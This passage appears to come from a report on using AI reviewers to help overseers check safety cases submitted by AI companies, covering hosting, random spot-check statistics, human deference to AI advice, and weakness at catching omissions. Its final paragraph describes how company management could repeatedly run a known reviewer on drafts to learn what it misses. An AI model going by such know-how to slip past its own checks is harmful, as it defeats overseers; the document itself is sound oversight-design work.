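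A regulator can best protect its own secrets and the company's by running the AI reviewer on its own systems. The Food and Drug Administration runs its AI tool, Elsa, in a secure government system, but it didn't have to get Elsa from a drug company. An AI regulator that wants the strongest reviewer will probably have to get it from a company it regulates. It could at least review each company with another developer's model. Small committees can't afford to run their own reviewer, but a regulator or a group of universities could run one for them.

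Spot checks can be combined with any of the other three. If the AI system marks all 400 factual claims in a safety case as matching the records, a staff member can check 30 at random. If those 30 contain no mistakes, the rule of three implies that up to about 10 per cent of the claims, or 40, could still be wrong. Finding no mistakes in 150 would lower the limit to about 2 per cent. The sample has to come from the claims the system approved, since the ones it flagged will get attention anyway.

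### The optimists and the sceptics

Optimists argue that the alternative to AI review is usually no review. Two part-time directors will not read 1,000 transcripts, and a system that finds 70 per cent of the errors for a few dollars is better than a director who doesn't read them. The committee can also measure the system's mistakes more easily than a consultant's. Debate has also helped people answer questions they could not have answered alone.

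*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers may defer to an AI system's suggestions, so having a person in the loop may not preserve independent judgment. A director who is short of time and can't follow the technical argument seems especially likely to defer. AI systems are also weakest at finding omissions, which are management's easiest way to mislead a committee.

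On balance, the evidence favours using AI systems to check figures but not to give advice. Whether they can find omissions depends largely on whether the overseer has a complete register for them to work through. A committee could reasonably let an AI system check every number in a safety case this year but refuse to ask it whether to approve the release.

None of these experiments included a management team that knew which reviewer the overseer would use. Management could run the same system on its own draft and keep revising until the system found no more problems. This might correct some errors, but it would also show management which omissions the system misses. The committee should therefore keep at least one of its reviewers secret from management and change it between releases.
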